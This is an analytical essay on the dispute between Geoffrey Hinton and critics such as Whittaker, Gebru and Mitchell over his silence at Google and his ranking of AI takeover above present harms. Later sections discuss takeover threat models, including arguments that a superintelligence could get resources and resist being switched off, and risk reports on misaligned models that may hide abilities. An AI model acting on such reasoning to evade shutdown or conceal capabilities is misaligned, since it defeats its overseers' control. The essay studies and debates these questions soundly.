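Whittaker was the harshest critic, telling Fast Company that Hinton's press appearances were an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks much earlier in their careers. She objected that he now enjoyed the "glow" of penitence after showing no solidarity with people trying to address harms already under way. She had not known him well at Google, though they sometimes attended the same conferences. When asked whether he had supported her own organising there, she said she had not seen him at any rally or taking on any of the work. She said he had not come out in support later either, when organising became risky and Google hired what she called a union-busting firm. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

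Mitchell told the Associated Press on 3 May that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after the company ousted Gebru (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

In her column the same week, *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner*, Olson argued that Hinton's concerns made sense but would have been more effective several years earlier, when researchers "who didn't have retirement to fall back on" were raising the alarm. She thought his fame might have protected him. Most AI scientists have no such protection, and she wrote that many keep quiet because a few large companies dominate the research and could damage their careers. She also disputed his statement that Google had acted "very responsibly". She credited the company with keeping LaMDA, a powerful language model,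 from the public for two years while it worked on safety and bias. But she thought responsibility also required openness, and Google had a history of stifling concerns raised by its own staff. When Olson asked Hinton why he had not spoken up earlier, he declined to answer.

### Project Maven

Whittaker's complaint about Hinton goes back to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google had a contract to build the software that picked out objects in the images. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew her colleagues' attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the armed forces would use the software to choose whom to kill. Whittaker called the discovery "a watershed moment". She thought Google would have crossed "a significant line" if it could do such work without dissent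 from its staff.

The protesters wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to pull out of Maven and adopt a policy against building technology for warfare. In early April 2018, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the number that month at about 4,000. By the end of the year it was above 4,500. The company's leaders resisted at first. Several employees resigned, and Google then decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

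Hinton did not sign the letter. He told Wired in December 2018 that as a Google executive he had not thought it his place to complain publicly, so he had "complained in private". He had gone to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said he was a bit upset about the contract too.

There is little reason to doubt that Hinton meant what he said privately about Maven. The New York Times reported when he resigned from Google that he had left an American university for Canada in the 1980s partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Whittaker's impression that he did nothing about Maven was therefore incomplete, but she had said only what she saw, and she could not have seen a private conversation.

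Hinton's private complaint to a founder may well have helped, and very few of the people who signed the letter could have made one. Nobody can separate its effect from that of thousands of signatures and several resignations, though Castelino attributes Google's decision to the protest. The complaint did nothing to protect the protesters, because neither they nor the managers deciding how to treat the organisers knew that one of the company's most eminent scientists agreed with them. Hinton told Wired about it in December, months after Google had given way. His reason for keeping it private has some force, since a vice-president is part of the management to which the letter was addressed, but senior engineers signed it despite their own rank.

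Whittaker told Fast Company that once the protest letter "blew up", she realised Google would eventually push her out, because "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out." Olson reports that Whittaker spent thousands of dollars on lawyers in 2018. "It's really, really scary to go up against Google," Whittaker told her. She left in 2019, after what she described as an ultimatum over her work on AI ethics. She now speaks of the time when "me and Meg" were "being fired", but Google says she chose to go, and Olson writes that she resigned. The dispute is over whether Google left her any acceptable alternative to resigning.

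Olson confuses two protests in her column. She wrote that Whittaker had helped to organise a walkout of 20,000 employees over Google's contracts with the Defense Department. That walkout, on 1 November 2018, was about sexual harassment, and it took place after Google had agreed to let Maven lapse. Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google’s Civil War*, describes how it began with 100 people leaving the Tokyo office and spread around the world. In Austin, employees observed two minutes of silence for victims of sexual assault. The walkout led Google to stop forcing employees to take sexual misconduct cases to private arbitration, while the earlier outcry ended its work on Maven (Fortune, 2019). Whittaker helped to organise both protests, which may be why Olson confused them. The mistake does not weaken Olson's point about the personal cost of opposing Google, but anyone who relies on her column will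 think that five times as many people protested against military work as signed the letter.

### Whittaker's argument about safety

Whittaker also told Fast Company that raising concerns is effective only if the people who raise them are safe. She assumed that their safety depends on colleagues speaking up when the company retaliates. In her view, a colleague who says nothing is therefore "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

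Her own career contradicts a literal reading of the first of these claims. She believed the Maven letter would cost her her job, and the letter worked anyway. Gebru was not safe either, and Google's treatment of her made the Stochastic Parrots paper far more famous than a review of existing research normally becomes.

The claim is more convincing when applied to employees who might speak next. Most employees will not risk their careers to raise a concern, and a company can discourage many of them by punishing a few who do. This effect is hard to measure because nobody learns about the warnings that people decide not to give. Olson's remark that scientists are afraid to speak is some evidence of it, though she gives no figures.

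The evidence that colleagues can protect a critic is mixed. Fortune (2021) reported that 2,700 Google employees had signed the letter backing Gebru by January 2021. Google did not take her back, and in February it fired Mitchell, her most prominent defender inside the company.

Samy Bengio's experience suggests that even a senior ally could do little for Gebru and Mitchell. He managed both women, and both considered him on their side. Google reduced his responsibilities in the February 2021 reorganisation that put the Ethical AI team under Marian Croak, as Fortune (2021) reported when he resigned that April. His farewell email called leaving his team "really difficult" and did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. If the women's own manager could not protect them, Hinton may not have been able to do much from another country.

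Hinton almost certainly could not have prevented Gebru's dismissal. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* describes him as a vice-president and engineering fellow, but he was not one of her managers. He also divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, according to Metis Strategy's *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton Helps Shape Google’s Drive*. Only 13 days passed between the order to withdraw the paper and her exit, and few people outside her chain of command knew about the dispute until it was over.

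Hinton had more opportunity to speak up after Gebru's exit. Mitchell's came eleven weeks later, and in that time Google was dealing with a petition, questions from Congress and its own internal inquiry. Hinton could have signed the petition. He could have said that a company which employs scientists should tell them who objects to their papers and why. Or he could have appealed privately to Brin, as he had over Maven. Brin had given up his executive post at the end of 2019, but he and his co-founder still controlled the company through their shares. Google cared about its standing among researchers, which Dean later admitted the affair had damaged, and losing a Turing Award winner over it would have been acutely embarrassing. Hinton was also in his seventies with a university to return to, so he was risking much less than Bengio. Still, Google might have fired Mitchell whatever he did, because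 her case also involved an alleged breach of data rules.

Thalen reports in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* that Gebru faced a wave of online harassment after she left Google. A few public words of respect from Hinton, one of the field's most admired figures, might have made the harassment easier to bear, whatever their effect on management.

Whittaker's conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. To endorse something is to approve of it, and people keep quiet for many other reasons, such as not having heard about the matter, being unsure who is right, or being afraid. More than 130,000 people worked for Google's parent company at the end of 2020, and about 2% of them signed the letter for Gebru. It would be absurd to say that the other 98% endorsed her removal. But silence for any reason makes it easier for a company to retaliate, and the silence of a person who had little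 to fear and whom everyone would have listened to makes the biggest difference. It is therefore fair to criticize Hinton for failing to help, which is less serious than approving of what Google did.

### Hinton's answer in August 2023

On CNN in May, Hinton passed over the question of whether he should have supported Gebru. He answered more directly three months later in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), where Gebru said that he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. According to the magazine's paraphrase, Hinton replied that he had not interacted with her while he was at Google, and that he had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views about it.

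His reply confirms that he deliberately kept quiet. No public comment by him from 2020 or 2021 on Gebru's or Mitchell's departure has surfaced, and he does not claim to have made one.

Hinton had a reasonable excuse for not taking Gebru's side in December 2020, because he had no first-hand knowledge of her work or her relationship with her managers. The central facts were in dispute, including whether she had resigned, and people who had worked with her for years disagreed about her. Given his reputation, he might also have done harm by backing the wrong account.

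Hinton's never having dealt with Gebru is a weaker excuse for saying nothing. Safiya Noble, a scholar who had written a book on racism in search engines, had never met Gebru either. She saw Gebru's tweet on the night of the firing and sent her a message asking, "Are you OK?" The two became friends. Rumman Chowdhury, another AI ethics researcher, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru that winter, and Twitter hired her the following spring to lead its own ethics team. Neither woman worked for Google, so it was easier for them to respond, but Noble's message shows that someone could support Gebru without knowing her.

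Both sides agreed that Google had told Gebru to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, and that it had not told her who objected. Hinton could have criticised that procedure without taking a view on whether she was a difficult colleague or whether the paper cited enough research. Dean later apologised for how the company had handled the matter. Waiting for an impartial account would not have helped, because Google never released the results of its investigation, as Rolling Stone India points out.

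Hinton's reported reply also leaves out Mitchell and concerns only Gebru. Mitchell worked in the same research division as Hinton, lost her job two and a half months after Gebru, and was now one of his accusers.

Hinton's conduct in the two episodes looks fairly consistent, since he avoided criticising his employer in public both times. He had a firm opinion about Maven and took it privately to Brin. He says he had no firm opinion about Gebru's firing, or at least that people he trusted pulled him in both directions, and he stayed out of it. He has not said whether he raised her case privately. He mentioned the conversation with Brin when Wired asked about Maven, so one might expect him to have mentioned a similar conversation about Gebru to Rolling Stone, but that is only a guess.

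The excuse also differs from what he said on CNN, that concerns are easier to voice after leaving a company. If only loyalty to Google had kept him from commenting on Gebru, he could have given Jake Tapper his opinion in that interview, the day after his resignation became public. He gave none then or in August. The most likely explanation is that he did not have a strong view of the affair, which is roughly what he told Rolling Stone and also what offended his critics.

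### The New Yorker remark of 2015

Olson charges that Hinton should have warned people about AI sooner. As evidence that he was already worried, she cites *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book on superintelligence had brought the idea of an AI takeover to a wide audience. The profile ends at a Royal Society conference in London, where Hinton, then at Google, gave the keynote speech. The reporter found him talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said that he thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", and that he believed agencies such as the NSA, the American signals-intelligence service, were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton passed over what he called "the usual arguments" and admitted that he found the prospect of discovery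 "too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who had used the word "sweet" about the atomic bomb.

The quotation is damaging, and Olson is right that it shows Hinton saw a danger and carried on. But the danger he described was abuse by governments. In the same conversation, he said he did not expect AI to arrive before 2070, so he was not concealing a belief that takeover was close. That date was 55 years away, which roughly matches the timescale he told the New York Times in 2023 he had once expected.

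Olson left out an exchange from the scene that would have supported her argument better. The reporter asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He made almost the same argument on CNN eight years later. So he had the core of his case for worrying about AI takeover by 2015, and the main change in 2023 was his estimate of when it would matter.

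Bostrom had complained about this attitude earlier the same day. When an audience member doubted that anyone could contain an advanced AI, he replied that people tended to fall into two camps, those who thought the problem was hopeless and those who thought it would solve itself, and that both had an excuse for making no effort now. Hinton then told him, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." If he meant Bostrom's first camp, he was not working on the problem because he thought nobody could solve it. Someone who believes that and also believes the danger is half a century away might not feel much urgency, but Hinton could still have told the public.

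In a sense Hinton did tell the public, because he said all this in front of a journalist while working for Google, and The New Yorker printed it. He stayed at Google for more than seven years afterwards, which is evidence against the idea that he could not talk about the dangers of AI until he resigned. The remarks are also evidence against Olson's suggestion that he kept his worries to himself, although a few remarks before drinks at a conference were much less than the campaign he began in 2023.

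Olson can fairly blame Hinton for a much shorter delay than "several years". By his own account, he came to believe that AI could soon surpass people only in roughly the year before he left Google. Thalen notes that Hinton declined to criticise Google and other companies publicly during that time, while his worries grew. If he had made up his mind by mid-2022, he waited less than a year to speak out, though ChatGPT was released in the meantime.

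### Leaving first or organising from inside

Hinton may have had a better reason than ease for leaving Google before speaking out. The IET columnist took him to believe that a senior employee of a big AI company should not take positions that mix technical knowledge with politics, economics and morality. The columnist's own view was that people would always wonder on whose behalf Hinton spoke. If Hinton had warned about chatbots while still at Google in early 2023, when the company was trying to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI, many readers would have suspected him of trying to slow down a rival. The columnist added that people might still question whom he spoke for after he left.

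When Fast Company put the remark to Whittaker, she replied, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." But she did not think speaking out after leaving was more effective. She had turned to labour organising because a company cannot function if enough of its workers collectively refuse to work. An employee who leaves alone gives up that leverage. Hinton also gave up his position as a vice-president who could take a complaint directly to a founder.

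How well each method works depends on what the warning is about. Hinton wanted to talk about the general direction of AI. His argument used no company secrets, and he could make it as well outside Google as inside, with fewer doubts about his motives. Gebru and Mitchell were studying the harms of models that Google was building and using, in jobs that allowed them to change its products. They would have lost much of that by leaving first. Gebru's dispute was also about whether employees could publish such research at all, and she could hardly have pressed that point if she had resigned before submitting the paper.

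Organising worked against Project Maven because the protesters had a single clear demand and Google needed them for the work they were refusing to do. It achieved much less for Gebru because Google had already ended her employment before anyone could organise, and would have had to reverse its decision.

The victory over Maven did not last either. In 2025 Google withdrew its promise not to use AI for harmful purposes, and Pentagon contracts followed, according to Common Dreams. When employees objected to a new military contract in 2026, Nolan found that they appeared to have far less influence than in 2018. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes several months of asking senior people known for caring about AI ethics to take a stand on military AI. Nearly all declined. Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, agreed to do something and publicly signed a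 brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company, in a lawsuit against the Pentagon. Dean kept his job, so a senior executive can speak out on a controversial question without resigning first, at least when criticizing the government and not Google.

The remaining argument for leaving is that it sets an example. When the news about Hinton broke, Catherine Olsson, who worked at Anthropic, tweeted that she often thought about what would make her quit her company or leave AI altogether, and that his decision would influence her. Olson hoped others would follow him in speaking up, but while they still had careers to lose.

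## The dispute over which harms are existential

Hinton's critics also objected to how he ranked the dangers of AI. He had told CNN that the concerns of earlier whistleblowers "aren't as existentially serious" as a takeover by intelligent machines. Whittaker told Fast Company she found it "stunning" that anyone would say this about the harms AI already causes to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. They disagreed partly because they were using the word "existential" in different senses.

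### Two senses of "existential"

Hinton's sense comes from philosophy. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper, classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" risk or find ways to live with the damage. A "terminal" one kills its victims or cripples their lives for good. Bostrom gave these examples:

| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
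|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A country or group | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2012 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out, stop developing for good, reach an advanced state that is hopelessly flawed, or reach a good one and then ruin it. An AI takeover that everyone survived could therefore still be an existential catastrophe if people never regained control of their future.

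The definition leaves out some of the worst things that people can do to each other. Bostrom's example was a Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade. He classed it as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, though it might be terminal for the groups it persecuted. He made clear that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, but he also wrote that for humankind as a whole, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". People who have reason to expect that they would be among the victims may well dislike this way of ranking harms.

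In ordinary English, a threat is existential if it endangers the existence or livelihood of whoever faces it, even if it doesn't endanger humanity. Whittaker used the word in this sense when she imagined Hinton thinking, "Those aren't existential to me." Rolling Stone India also used it this way in its August 2023 feature on the women who had warned about AI, calling the worsening of racism and sexism "an existential concern".

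The feature described how software had put one woman's liberty and another's access to housing at risk. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after face-recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect, and they held her for 11 hours. In Los Angeles, caseworkers told an older Black woman, whom researchers called Mellow, that her score on a "vulnerability index" made her ineligible for housing. She appealed several times without success, and got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event. Bostrom's scheme covers such dangers, since he counted a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal risk to one person.

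Hinton's remark was nearly true by definition in the technical sense of "existential", but in the everyday sense it was false and an insult to the people whose lives AI had damaged. He bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding because he was speaking to a television audience that mostly knew only the everyday sense.

Even the technical meaning of "existential" is disputed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as a notable example of treating existential and social risks as separate. Kasirzadeh proposes that an existential catastrophe, which philosophers usually imagine as a sudden, decisive event, could also build up from smaller harms. False information could erode trust in elections and the press, automation could disrupt the economy, and surveillance could weaken trust in government. Each problem would make the others harder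 to repair, until a shock that a healthy society could absorb caused an irreversible collapse.

If this is right, some of the harms ethics researchers study cause existential risk as Bostrom defines it, and Hinton was wrong to set their concerns aside as different in kind. But Kasirzadeh describes a possible route and does not estimate how likely it is. The last step is the hardest to support, because societies have usually recovered from collapse. The argument is also stronger for some present harms than for others. Mass disinformation could plausibly help bring down a civilisation, but it is difficult to see how a face classifier's errors would. The critics' point is that those errors matter because of what they do to the people affected, whether or not they might lead to a global collapse.

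Even when Hinton and his critics agree on a definition of "existential", they disagree about how likely an AI takeover is and whether a danger to everyone in the future should come before harm to some people now. The critics also think talking about the future danger makes the present harm harder to deal with.

### Hinton's restatement

Rolling Stone India asked Hinton whether he stood by what he had said on CNN. He replied that the possibility of digital intelligence becoming much smarter than people and replacing them was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

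He stated his view better here than on CNN. He dropped the ambiguous word, specified that he meant a threat to humanity, and acknowledged that the less serious problem might be the more urgent one. The magazine's summary, that he was more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", leaves out his remark about urgency. His critics could reply that the remark committed him to nothing, since he did not say who should confront discrimination or how, and he was using his own time and fame to warn about takeover.

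But Hinton had given bias some thought before. In the December 2018 Wired interview in which he described his private complaint about Project Maven, he said that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform and run experiments to find out whether a system is biased. He thought it would be a disaster to insist that a system explain its decisions, because people cannot explain most of their own.

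Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face classifiers that year was such an experiment. But "Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, later argued that testing a finished system was not enough, and that developers should take care with the training data from the start. So Hinton and the ethics researchers agreed that biased systems were a real problem, but disagreed about how much testing could help.

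### How the ranking depends on probability

Hinton's ranking does not follow from the definition of existential risk. Bostrom claimed that existential risks are more serious than others "for any fixed probability", meaning when both are equally likely. Discrimination by AI systems has already happened, while a takeover may never happen, so comparing them requires combining the size of each harm with its probability.

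The usual way to compare an uncertain harm with a certain one is to multiply each harm's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that AI systems now in use will certainly cause 100,000 deaths, and that there is a 1% chance of an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths from a takeover is then 80 million, which makes it 800 times as serious as the present harm. If the chance of a takeover is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, and the takeover is less than a tenth as serious. The two harms are equally serious if the chance is one in 80,000.

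Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that people who had examined the matter typically put existential risk from all causes this century at 10% to 20%, and that these estimates relied "heavily on subjective judgment". Such figures show that many informed people are worried, but they are still guesses about something that has never happened, and a survey cannot refute a critic who guesses one in a million.

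Bostrom's own figures are much larger because he counted everyone who might live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on it. A one-in-a-million chance of losing that future is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. On these assumptions, almost any chance of extinction outweighs almost any present harm, so the dispute about probability hardly matters.

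This result should make readers suspicious of the assumptions behind it. Bostrom openly assumed that the value of lives can be added up, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they already exist. Someone who thinks the living have a stronger claim than people who may never be born can reject the larger sum and still be very worried about the deaths of 8 billion people. Bostrom called his advice to prioritize avoiding existential catastrophe "a rule of thumb", and accepted that there were other moral ends.

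Even the smaller sum is hard to calculate for the harms that ethics researchers study, because most victims of discrimination do not die of it. Including a wrongful arrest means deciding what fraction of a death it equals, and no fact about AI can settle that. A total also leaves out who suffers and who benefits. "Stochastic Parrots" had objected that people in the Maldives would bear the environmental harm of language models built for English speakers, and adding up the harms and benefits would not make that fairer.

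Another question is how much anyone can do about each risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a risk is more serious "if our actions can make that probability significantly greater or smaller". In the invented example, a safety programme that cut the chance of takeover from 1% to 0.99% would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, enough to justify heavy spending. A programme that did not change the chance would prevent none, however great the danger. Hinton said in May 2023 that he did not know of a solution. Ethics researchers could often name solutions to the harms they studied, such as better test data or a rule against police arresting someone based on a face match alone.

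The more serious of two problems is not always the more urgent. A patient with high blood pressure and a broken wrist needs the wrist set today, although the blood pressure is more likely to kill them. Discrimination by AI is urgent because it harms more people the longer it continues. A future danger can also be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Bostrom argued that humanity cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because it would not survive a mistake. If Hinton was right that machines might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, and if controlling them requires decades of research, that research was already overdue in 2023.

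### Objections to the prediction of a takeover

Some of the critics' objections were reasons to doubt that an AI takeover would happen, and only these bear directly on whether Hinton was right. Others explained why a man like him would believe in one.

Whittaker told Fast Company that she saw no evidence that large machine-learning models "have the spark of consciousness". Hinton's argument that a machine could take control requires only that it be very good at finding the steps towards a goal, not that it be conscious. Chess programs do this well enough to beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

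She could more reasonably have said that there was no evidence of a coming takeover. That was nearly true in May 2023, when Hinton had an argument but no experiment to support it. Defenders of his position reply that a lack of evidence does not make something safe. Bostrom compared the situation to standing outside a cave without knowing whether a hungry lion lives in it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, replies that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

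The principle is sound but limited. People can imagine many very unlikely disasters, and they cannot prepare for all of them. Before avoiding a cave, a person would want some reason to think lions live nearby. Hinton's reason for concern was his argument about subgoals and manipulation, so whether the objection holds depends on how good that argument is.

Whittaker also said that "we can still unplug the servers", and that the data centres depend on water and a stable climate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of reply. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, chiefly through misuse. The paper also describes an argument by Blake Richards and colleagues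 that a superintelligent machine would need people to supply its chips and electricity, so it would want to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on these safeguards once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would plan and persuade far better than any human, so it would probably find ways to get resources and keep itself running. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that such a machine is coming, but it doesn't help show that one is, because it takes the machine's abilities from the definition. Whittaker was talking about the systems of 2023, which people could switch off.

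Whittaker's stronger point was that a handful of corporations decide which AI systems get built. If so, the time to prevent an AI takeover is before anyone builds a system capable of one, while the companies still control their systems and can shut them off. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause rested on much the same idea. Whittaker thought the takeover was "largely kind of made up", but someone who took it seriously would have as much reason as she did to want outside control over those companies.

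Gebru objected that talk of AI wiping out humanity shifts responsibility away from the people who make it. Such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", she told The Guardian (2023) in an interview published three weeks after Hinton's resignation. She said it allows the makers to say that the tool is super-powerful and nobody knows what it will do. Her answer to them was, "You're building something with certain characteristics for your profit."

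A machine can take steps that nobody chose for it without being a person or bearing any blame. Whether an AI system will do this on a dangerous scale depends on how it works, not on whether it is called a tool. Saying that a product may get out of control also does not excuse the company that sells it. If a zoo warns visitors that its tiger might escape, most people will hold the zoo more responsible for the fence. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about arguments that trace the dangers of AI to human failings. If every disaster with a technology counts as a human failing, then an AI takeover does too, but classifying it that way does not make it less likely.

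Gebru's objection is more convincing as a complaint about how people talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, concludes that organisations may overstate the systems' independence and so obscure the decisions of the people who design and use them. It adds that researchers have yet to establish what part such language plays in drawing attention away from present harms. The complaint fits Hinton in some ways. He consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work if he had not, and he praised Google's conduct in the same week that he warned about machines seizing power. A listener could easily have concluded that nobody was responsible for the danger.

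The evidence on takeover has improved since 2023, mainly because outside researchers now check the claims that AI companies make about their own models. They look for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the estimate for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm.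 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR used much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published a few weeks later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. However, METR was assessing existing models, which are far less capable than those in Hinton's forecast.

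The evidence for present harms is more direct, because it includes people who can describe what happened to them. Rolling Stone India reported that by August 2023 Detroit faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed false facial recognition matches. Amazon had dropped a recruiting tool that had learned to favour men because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. Workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive material to help train ChatGPT reported severe trauma, and some took home as little as $1.32 an hour. These cases prove that AI systems and the companies behind them have harmed people, but they cannot show how often the systems in use in 2026 discriminate. Measuring that well would require new tests of current products.

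### Explanations of why Hinton feared a takeover

To explain Hinton's ranking, Whittaker imagined him thinking that present harms did not affect him because he had millions of dollars and many investments in AI start-ups. She suggested that he instead feared a world in which "men like me would not be the most powerful entities".

Hinton had invested in Cohere, an AI company, according to O'Brien. But Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told O'Brien that talk of an "extinction-level event" was unproductive and harmful to practical policy. If Hinton's investments had decided his opinions, one might expect him to agree with Gomez. Frightening predictions may also make AI companies seem more powerful and thus more valuable. Since a financial motive could account equally well for raising the alarm and for dismissing it, it does not explain much about Hinton's position.

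Mitchell objected that Hinton was in a position to overlook what was happening to other people. She told O'Brien that it was "a privilege" for him to pass over the discrimination that AI was already spreading. She also mentioned hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent, and said that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

Mitchell's criticism was a little unfair to Hinton, who had talked that week about lost jobs and fake images as well as takeover. But those dangers affect more or less everybody, and Mitchell was talking about harms that fall mainly on women and minorities. Hinton said little about those harms until Rolling Stone asked him in August. He could have warned about both immediate harms and takeover, as Yoshua Bengio did. Bengio had warned for years about biased data, automated weapons and disruption to jobs, and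 in May 2023 he told O'Brien that both the short-term and the long-term dangers were "very serious".

Mitchell's remark can be read as an explanation of Hinton's fears, but explaining them does not change the probability of an AI takeover. It can also be read as a criticism of how he used his influence. That criticism has some force even if he was right about the danger, because a famous scientist who believes discrimination needs urgent attention could mention it without being asked.

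Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's ethics team, applied a similar explanation to everyone who shared Hinton's fears. She told Rolling Stone India that it was "unsurprising" that they tended to be of a certain race, sex and income. They rarely suffer from inequality, she said, because they are rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape it, and so they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. She also called "insane" the idea that only the people who had built the dangerous technology were qualified to deal with it.

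Wealth and status may well shape what people fear, though Chowdhury offered no data to support this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records only one speaker who took the idea further, arguing that men talk about extinction because a more intelligent machine would threaten their status.

Wealth and a lack of experience with discrimination may help explain why someone fears an AI takeover, but they don't show that a takeover is unlikely. The same kind of explanation could be applied to the critics, who had built careers and institutions on the study of present harms and could be said to have a stake in them, but it would be no better as evidence about AI.

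Explanations of this kind help people decide how far to trust someone's unsupported judgment. Listeners could assess Hinton's arguments regardless of who he was, but when he offered only a feeling about how dangerous the future looked, it was reasonable to ask what might have influenced him. Chowdhury's point also applies to what people overlook. Buolamwini discovered that face-detection software failed on dark skin when it failed on hers, a problem her light-skinned roommate would not have noticed. A field of people like Hinton would probably be slow to find such problems, whether or not they were right about AI takeover.

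### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Whittaker and Gebru said talk of a takeover was distracting people from real harms. If they were right, Hinton's warnings did damage even if accurate, and his statement that bias needed urgent attention would not have made up for it. Researchers can test whether such talk distracts people, but they cannot test how probable a takeover is.

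Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

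The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, although concern about those harms should have fallen if the distraction theory were right. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

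In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for results that would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Reading a few headlines about extinction probably does not make people care much less about discrimination or false information, though a small effect remains possible.

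Other evidence suggests that warnings of extinction do not strongly affect the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long.

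But the critics were mainly worried about people with power, and a survey of the public cannot show what those people do. Survey participants can rate both dangers as serious, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on research into both takeover and discrimination, and a parliament has limited time for debate. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people had read five headlines, while politicians and journalists heard such warnings from famous scientists for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also distinguishes public opinion from the decisions of people with power, and treats the effect on funding, regulation and political agendas as an open question.

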